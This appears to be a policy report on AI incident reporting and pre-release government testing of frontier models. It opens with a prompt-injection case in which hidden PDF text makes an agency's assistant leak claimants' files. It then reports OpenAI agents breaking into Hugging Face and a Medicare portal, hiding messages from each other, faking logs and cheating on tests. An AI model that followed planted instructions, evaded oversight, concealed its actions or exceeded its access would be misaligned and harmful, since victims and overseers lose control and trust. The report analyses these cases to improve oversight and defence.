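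By noon the analysts have found parts of 41 case files in 84 web requests. They search other uploads for the same hidden text and find it in two more PDFs. A caseworker opened one of them on Friday, and it made the assistant send out six other files in six requests, too few to set off the alarm. The leak therefore began three days earlier than anyone thought and affects 47 files. A privacy official starts identifying the claimants, while a lawyer works out whom the agency must notify and by when.

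On Tuesday the engineers quarantine the PDFs and remove their text from the working copies of the assistant's memory and search index. The AI company has no patch, and an earlier version of the model is vulnerable to the same attack, so the engineers restrict the assistant's access. It can now open only the claim the caseworker is working on and visit only a short list of approved websites. The engineers also issue new credentials with these narrower permissions.

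The engineers test the changes on Wednesday, using a separate copy of the system with invented case files. First they try to reach a forbidden website and another claimant's file through each of the assistant's tools, and every attempt must fail. Ordinary software enforces these limits and should behave the same way each time, so they don't need to repeat each test hundreds of times.

The model is less predictable, so the engineers test it 300 times with the original PDF and reworded versions. It tries to follow the hidden instructions nine times, and the new restrictions block every attempt. The engineers also run 100 routine tasks. Six fail because the caseworker needs to compare two linked claims, so the engineers allow access to linked claims and repeat the permission tests.

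On Thursday the security chief and the chief AI officer approve restarting the assistant in one office because it can no longer send records to an unapproved site. It still followed a stranger's instructions in 3 percent of the tests, and a malicious document could make it write a false summary, so caseworkers must check each summary against the original letter before they decide a claim.

The team meets the following week to review the response. The alarm had worked as designed on Friday, but the agency had set it to ignore fewer than 50 requests to an unfamiliar site. The analysts lower the limit to one request.

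## Reporting AI incidents: who must be told, and how fast

In the disability-benefits example, a lawyer had to work out whom the agency must notify and how soon. That question is harder for a company whose AI agent has broken into someone else's system. Governments wrote most cybersecurity reporting rules for victims, who usually know they were attacked but not by whom. Newer AI rules require developers to report incidents, but mostly only disasters, and arguably didn't cover the best-known AI incidents of 2026.

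### The rules and their deadlines

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | To whom | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Yes, since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incident involving their model | The same | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, for signatories |
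| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Serious incident | National authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Little effect until the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
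| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | The state's new digital office, DIGIT | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | State authorities | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | No; effective 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
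| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA), as proposed | About 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours after payment | No, final rule under White House review |
| Australia's critical-infrastructure law | Operators of listed infrastructure | Cyber incident affecting it | Australian Signals Directorate | 12 hours after awareness if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 | Yes |

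The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents involving such models, as the wording in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* shows. The deadlines are in the code of practice, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Under the code, the time limit for the first report starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Developers may show compliance in ways other than following the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

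Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on it does not cover Article 55. The draft handles uncertainty sensibly, since a provider that can't tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, which California and New York set at more than 10²⁶ operations. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and the public can report incidents. New York opened a portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures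 Act* (2026) describes similar deadlines in Illinois.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has been slower. CISA missed its September 2026 target for the final rule and sent it for White House review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The proposed duty to report depends on what happened to the victim, so an intrusion by an AI agent could count as easily as one by a person.

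Australia also requires many businesses to report ransom payments within 72 hours, and organisations to report breaches of personal information that are likely to cause serious harm. Like the duty in the table, these duties apply to the organisation that suffered the attack or held the data.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 during an internal test of their hacking ability. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

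Of the three state laws in the table, only California's was in force at the time. It has four categories of critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois share. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought the attack might meet the first two conditions and was least likely to meet the last. On 10 August a state official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

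The official gave that answer before some of the most relevant evidence was public. In July, Arnold and Llerena had noted that outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which greatly strengthens the case that they were being deceptive. A company's duty to report an incident shouldn't depend on facts it can learn only by finishing an investigation.

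California's emergency office defended SB 53, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That's reasonable for incidents such as a stolen laptop, which need no special regime, but an unreleased model breaking into another company is among the main incidents such a law is meant to cover. OpenAI itself has asked California to toughen the law, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

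OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. If the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, it ended on 25 July. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* argues that Article 55 duties begin only when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased research model. The code covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which supports the view that duties begin before release, but a voluntary code can't add to the duties set by the law behind it.

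If CIRCIA had been in force and had covered Hugging Face, the company would have had to report the break-in by 19 July at the latest, because it clearly believed by 16 July that someone had broken in. That deadline fell a day before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. CISA would have learned of an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin, and could then have asked the few companies with models capable of such an attack to check their logs. It would not have known why the agent escaped.

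None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report what it noticed in the weeks before the attack, because nobody had yet suffered serious harm. OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. The later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, covered only 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded.

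### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI told the government on 10 September, about 12 weeks after the intrusion.

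The files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angrier about the delay. He said the government would investigate why its own systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

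No Australian reporting duty clearly bound OpenAI. The 12-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply to operators of listed infrastructure, which probably excludes a government statistics portal. They also start only when the operator becomes aware of an incident, and Services Australia, which runs the portal, was unaware of this one. The privacy rules concern personal information, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had accessed any. A government taskforce is considering whether the law is fit for purpose, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

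The foreign rules fit the breach little better. California's threshold requires physical harm, catastrophic damage or deception that increases catastrophic risk. The EU code's five-day reporting period could have started in August, but only if the breach counted as "serious", and OpenAI would have reported it to EU authorities instead of the Australian government.

Despite these doubts, the next table treats each deadline as applying to both cases. The dates for Medicare are the latest possible, because OpenAI may have known before 12 August. The seven-day limit comes from the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress described below.

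| Deadline, counted from OpenAI's discovery | Hugging Face (20 July) | Medicare (12 August) |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 23 July | 15 August |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 25 July | 17 August |
| 7 days (proposed US bill) | 27 July | 19 August |
| 15 days (California) | 4 August | 27 August |
| What OpenAI did | Public statement on 21 July | Email to Services Australia on 10 September |

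OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face would have met every deadline, although a blog post does not replace a report to a regulator. The company's Medicare email would have been two weeks late even under California's rule.

But meeting the deadline might not have helped Services Australia, because the Californian, New York and EU rules send reports to public authorities and do not require the developer to tell the organisation its agent entered. The victim needs the information most urgently, because it may need to fix the weakness the agent used before someone else finds it. A better rule would require the developer to warn the victim as soon as it identifies one, and would set a separate deadline for reporting to the regulator.

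Someone also has to read the warning promptly. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tips, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours until a daily check. Services Australia did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email. Governments that want fast reports therefore need a published contact point with staff on duty at night, which developers could reasonably be expected to telephone.

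### When the clock should start

Nearly every rule starts the deadline when the company discovers or becomes aware of an incident, because a company can't report something it hasn't noticed. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour limit that ran from the event would have expired about seven weeks before OpenAI documented the intrusion. Auditors can easily check a deadline that runs from the event, however, because the event's date doesn't depend on what the company admits to knowing.

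Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that California's law doesn't define "discover", which leaves room for argument about when discovery happens. OpenAI explained the gap between August and September as time spent "validating and investigating the facts", and a company could say the same about almost any delay. New York's wording is tighter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the reporting period also starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't finished checking.

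The 72-hour limit was among the most contentious points in New York's negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The first report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, and the developer can amend it later. This weakens the usual objections to short deadlines, which are that engineers should spend the first days containing the incident and that early reports contain mistakes. Arnold and Llerena accept slower reporting for many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, if a simple notice comes first and the details follow. That seems fast enough for a regulator that wants to learn from incidents, but too slow for a victim with a vulnerable server.

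A reporting rule doesn't help, however it is worded, if the developer never looks for incidents. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, according to TNW. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident gives a careless company more time than a careful one, and a cynical company might prefer not to search its old logs at all.

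GovAI's brief therefore recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, and making it easier to identify whose agent took an action. A victim that could identify the agent could notify the developer, and so start the developer's reporting deadline. Letting outsiders report incidents directly, as California and New York do, has a similar benefit. A report should also give the date of the first internal warning, so that regulators can see how long the company took to recognise the incident.

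### Near misses

The EU code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers that sign the code must include any connected pattern of near misses when they report a serious incident, but the code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own. GovAI wants reporting rules to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

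Aviation offers an encouraging precedent. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to a NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Pilots have filed a very large number of reports, many about events in which nobody was hurt. Unlike a pilot, who notices a near collision, an AI developer may have to search billions of runs to find an agent's misbehaviour.

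Volume is the strongest objection to reporting near misses. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every failed attempt needed its own report, regulators would receive a pile of trivial ones, and the serious ones would be easy to miss. A workable rule could separate cases by how far the agent got:

- The agent enters an outside organisation's system without permission. The developer reports within days, even if the agent does no damage.
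- The agent defeats a barrier but stays inside the company. The developer sends a short report, with a full one on request.
- The barrier holds. The developer counts such attempts and reports totals every few months.

Under the second rule, officials could have heard about a May or June breakout before the attack on Hugging Face. The third rule would add little work, because large developers must already send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. New York will require the same. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the companies that search hardest for problems don't look the most dangerous.

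The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in June 2026, would cover some near misses. Developers would have seven days from discovery to tell the Commerce Department about models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if no harm followed, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would decide which models the duty covers, so it could exclude weaker models whose misbehaviour poses little danger.

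A reporting duty limited to frontier developers could miss incidents involving other models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on ordinary machines could power a self-spreading attack. The developer of such a model may not be monitoring its use, so businesses that deploy agents would have to report instead. Their duty might apply only when an agent enters another organisation's system, because a broader one would burden thousands of small companies.

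### Confidentiality

Developers worry that reports will expose trade secrets, help attackers and attract lawsuits. California and New York address the first two concerns by exempting incident reports from public records laws. California will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, according to the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York will do the same from 2028.

The obvious drawback is that other developers may not hear of a failure they could have avoided. Because there are so few frontier developers, even an anonymised summary might either identify the company or leave out the useful details. Arnold and Llerena argue for more sharing with the federal government and allied countries. They note that outside experts, including employees of rival AI companies, publicly asked many of the best questions about Hugging Face.

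It makes sense to keep the raw report confidential, warn affected organisations at once, and publish a technical account once the weakness no longer helps attackers. After a serious incident, an independent investigator could write that account. GovAI recommends such investigations and notes that the EU doesn't require them. The terms should let the investigator examine the company's own decisions, which METR and Redwood Research had to leave out.

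### Duplicate reports

A listed company that works for the US military could have to report one break-in to several authorities. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that cleared defence contractors already have 72 hours to tell the Department of War, while listed companies have four days to disclose to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. CIRCIA will also require a report to CISA. An AI developer might also have to notify California, New York, Illinois and the EU.

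Industry and members of Congress have objected to the breadth of CIRCIA. The proposed rule exempts companies that report to another federal agency if CISA has an information-sharing agreement with that agency, so the exemption's usefulness depends on those agreements. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

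California and New York agencies can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict in place of compliance with their own, although New York would still require a copy of the report. The federal rule must be meant to address catastrophic AI risk, so CIRCIA probably wouldn't qualify. There may be no qualifying rule until Congress passes something like Moran's bill or Trump's task force turns its discussion of national reporting standards into a rule.

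A shared form for the first notice would remove much of the repetition, even if reporting laws still differed. The company would fill in the basic facts once, send them to every authority that needs them, and meet the earliest deadline. It would still have to answer different questions later, because a financial regulator and an AI testing body need different details.

### Penalties

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that late amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million and limited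 some categories of incident to those causing actual harm. In August 2026 the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Illinois will allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules or for giving incomplete information. The EU fine is a much stronger deterrent for a large company, though the Commission had not announced any enforcement step when it confirmed OpenAI's report on the German wiki.

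Large fines can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours for candid, early reports, and act legal says the Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. As with software vulnerabilities, the protection should cover reporting an incident but not the conduct that led to it. The heaviest penalties should be for concealment, false statements and destroying logs. A developer that finds an intrusion in an old log and reports it the same week should fare clearly better than one that waits a month.

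### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An escaped agent could enter a Chinese government system as easily as an Australian one, and Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an American intelligence operation. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue on AI. The next exchange was due by November.

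As of early December, the two governments do not appear to have published a definition of a reportable incident, a deadline for telling each other, or any example of the channel in use. They would find it hard to agree on a definition, because neither will want to discuss intrusions by its own spies, and an early call about an "accident" could be a cover story. The channel might still help in the narrow set of cases where one government can quickly supply logs showing that a company's test went wrong.

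That requires the company to tell the government first. The United States has no general federal rule requiring AI developers to report an escaped agent. Australia, a close ally, was notified by email only after twelve weeks.

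## Getting access to a model before it is released

A reporting rule gives officials information only after something has gone wrong. Testing a model before its release could show them how well it hacks while the developer still has time to strengthen its safeguards or hold it back. But the model is on the developer's computers, and in most countries the developer can legally refuse to let anyone else test it.

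Five arrangements existed in December 2026, and only one of them has a legal penalty for refusing.

| Arrangement | What the company hands over | When | Confidentiality | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | The model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed | Before and after release | Classified testing possible; no public transparency in the earlier agreements | No stated penalty |
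| Executive Order 14409 | Access to a covered frontier model | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Nondisclosure, security and intellectual-property terms | No stated penalty |
| UK AISI's arrangements | Whatever the company agrees to | Before or after release | Agreed with each company | No penalty |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access to the model, possibly including source code | When the AI Office requests it, probably after release | Legal protection for trade secrets | Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for a large company |
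| White House Accord | Nothing to the government; an outside auditor examines the company's controls | No fixed point before release | Not specified | No penalty |

### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. By the time it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some of these tested advanced models that their developers had still not released. The total also seems to include tests of models already on sale, so it doesn't show how often CAISI got access to a model before its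 release.

Developers often give CAISI a version with weakened safeguards or none. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn that its refusals work, but they also need to know what it could do for someone who stole it and removed its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use material they couldn't show the developer.

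Government testers can get access to a model in two ways. They can send questions to it on the company's servers, but the company may be able to read the questions and work out what the government fears. Or the company can copy the weights to a government computer, which keeps the questions secret but gives thieves a second place to steal the model from. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems. Neither NIST's announcement nor Executive Order 14409 specifies which kind of access developers should give.

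Britain also relies on cooperation. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed in principle that governments should test their models before release. Almost six months later, Politico reported that most of them had still not given the British institute early access. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Cooperation therefore improved without a law, but the companies decided how quickly.

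### The EU's enforceable power

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents don't show whether it is complying with the Act, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint outside experts and request access through the company's programming interface or by other technical means. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse access. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

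These are strong powers over a model on the European market, but they may not apply to an unreleased one. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so officials may hear of the model months before its release. It is much less clear whether they can demand to test it then, because the Act's duties may not begin until release. Developers that signed the code of practice must send the AI Office a report on a new model's risks by the time they release it, but the report describes the developer's own tests and gives officials no time to run theirs before release.

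As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any use of its power to demand access. A company that wanted to avoid a demand could release its model outside Europe first, but it would lose European revenue until it released the model there.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump called off the first signing of the order, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed on 2 June gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a voluntary testing scheme.

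Section 3(a) covers the classified benchmarks (standard tests) and the threshold for covered frontier models. The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate" (Federal Register), so a company might never learn how its model scored.

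One of the three things a developer can do under Section 3(b) is ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. The threshold is secret, so asking is the only sure way to find out.

A developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many summaries wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. The government's window would open on 1 September at the earliest, three months before the public could use the model. This makes sense if the aim is to learn about a dangerous model before anyone outside the company has it. But "up to" sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days. The order also doesn't specify when the window falls if a developer skips the partners and releases directly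 to the public.

Finally, the developer can work with the government to choose the trusted partners.

Section 3(c) stops agencies from using section 3 as the legal basis for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, but it doesn't take away powers they have under other laws, such as export controls. Under its closing provisions, the order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. A developer would need a separate contract to sue on if the government kept its model for 45 days or leaked its secrets.

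### The framework nobody outside has seen

The administration finished the framework on time. In early August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would discuss it at a meeting that Tuesday, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself isn't, so the White House could publish it without declassifying anything.

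The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies were required to release results or disclose who had taken part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had asked the White House to publish it, but no public version appears to have come out by early December.

Outsiders therefore know about the reviews mostly from companies and leaks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that people familiar with the matter told Politico the reviews would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper models.

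The same article defended the secrecy, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Secrecy also helps because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them.

These are good reasons to classify the questions and scores, but not to hide how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and whether a developer can challenge it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls on encryption and computer chips. For decades the government published the key length or processor performance at which its rules applied, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI with a public measure of computing power or ability, so that developers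 know when to expect a review. It would be cruder than the NSA's benchmarks, but it would only be used to choose which models get a closer look.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that at the time of the June order the president had wanted the government to examine frontier models before release, but that he now endorsed what he called "self-policing".

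Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and give a committee of its board responsibility for the results. The auditor would assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Assessing controls is different from measuring how dangerous a model is, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring works well without finding out whether the model can break into a power station.

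Trump called the accord "morally binding", and some of the steps were ones the companies already took or had promised, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the signatories again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates:

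- By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The companies also choose and pay the auditors, and the White House's summary of the meeting, as Reuters reported it, doesn't mention publishing the audit findings.

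### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Even some of the companies want a law, but they and their critics disagree about what powers it should give the government. OpenAI published a blueprint in June 2026 under which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes, but could not "approve or block deployments". Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes a reader's complaint that the document is unclear about what should happen if the tests suggest a model is too dangerous to release. By September OpenAI was asking Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). This may go further than the blueprint, since the word "gates" suggests a power to block releases.

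Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill under which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. This would presumably have prevented the government's June order against Anthropic, so the company has an obvious interest in the clause. But an independent judge would also protect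 against political pressure.

On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would give the government much more power. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The review would take 30 days, extendable by another 30, and would cover hacking and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

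*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which names no author, compares AI to nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree within six months on a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each level. Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to their buildings and to models still in development. The Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories in this way. The document doesn't specify whether an examiner could stop a release.

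The best-known bill, the FRONTIER Act, may change testing less than its name suggests. Sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, it grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft published in June with provisions on transparency, independent audits and security testing. Much of the debate since then has been over whether it should override state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a version that would keep state laws stricter than the federal one, but the revised bill text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

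Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for an AI law in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes federal testing as a central part of them.

### Which models go untested

The usual objection to voluntary testing is that a company can opt out. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". So far the biggest American developers have mostly taken part. Five had agreements with CAISI by May, but Meta, which signed the White House Accord, did not. No company is publicly known to have refused a review under the June order, but this is weak evidence of full participation because nobody has to disclose a refusal.

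A company is most likely to refuse access when testing matters most, for example when its own tests have gone badly and a rival is about to release a competing model. A legal duty would remove the option to refuse, but it might make access worse in ordinary cases. CAISI gets models without safeguards because developers choose to help, and a company forced to give access could comply with a slow connection and no engineers to answer questions. A law would have to specify what counts as adequate access, as Article 92 partly does by mentioning source code.

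De Mooy doubts that the American scheme is voluntary in practice. Before the framework was ready, the government had shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days with an export control order, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to a limited group two weeks before everyone else. She thinks companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. There is no public evidence that the government used the order to punish a refusal to share a model. But a developer that has watched a competitor lose nineteen days of business has a strong reason to agree to share its models. A published legal duty with limits would arguably protect it better than an informal request from the same government.

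Requiring developers to provide access would leave other gaps. A Chinese developer with no American office can ignore an American law, and officials could test its open-weight models only after release, when anyone can download them. Anthropic's proposed rules would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, because they apply only to developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research.

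The most serious gap in access is for models that a developer uses internally without releasing, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. The June order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, so internal use alone wouldn't necessarily give the government any access. The examiners in the unsigned framework could see such models because they would be present during training. A less demanding alternative would be to require access before a company runs a model above a certain level of ability as an agent on its own network, whether or not it plans to sell the model.

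### Delay, and the case against a licence

Voluntary agreements are quick to set up. CAISI finished its first 40 evaluations while Congress debated, and it could rewrite its agreements without new legislation. But the next administration can rewrite them just as easily.

Reviews under the American AI Security Act could cause long delays, because the bill covers substantially modified models as well as new ones. A developer that made a major change every three months could have a model under review for up to 240 days a year, if every review used its extension. Some of that time would overlap with the developer's own testing. But the reviews would also delay hospitals and banks that want to use the model to find their own vulnerabilities, without delaying foreign competitors.

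The bill automatically clears a model for release if the agency misses its deadline. This protects developers from an agency that never decides, but a short-staffed agency would let models through before it finished testing them, probably during the busiest months. One possible compromise is to let developers release a model to trusted partners, but not yet to the public, when its review is late.

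Dean Ball, who helped draft the AI Action Plan, opposes a licensing body like the one that approves medicines. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one regulator, that industry and anti-AI groups would both pressure it, and that it would concentrate too much power. He also rejects doing nothing, and wants private organisations to do much of the checking of safety claims. Gottheimer replies that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

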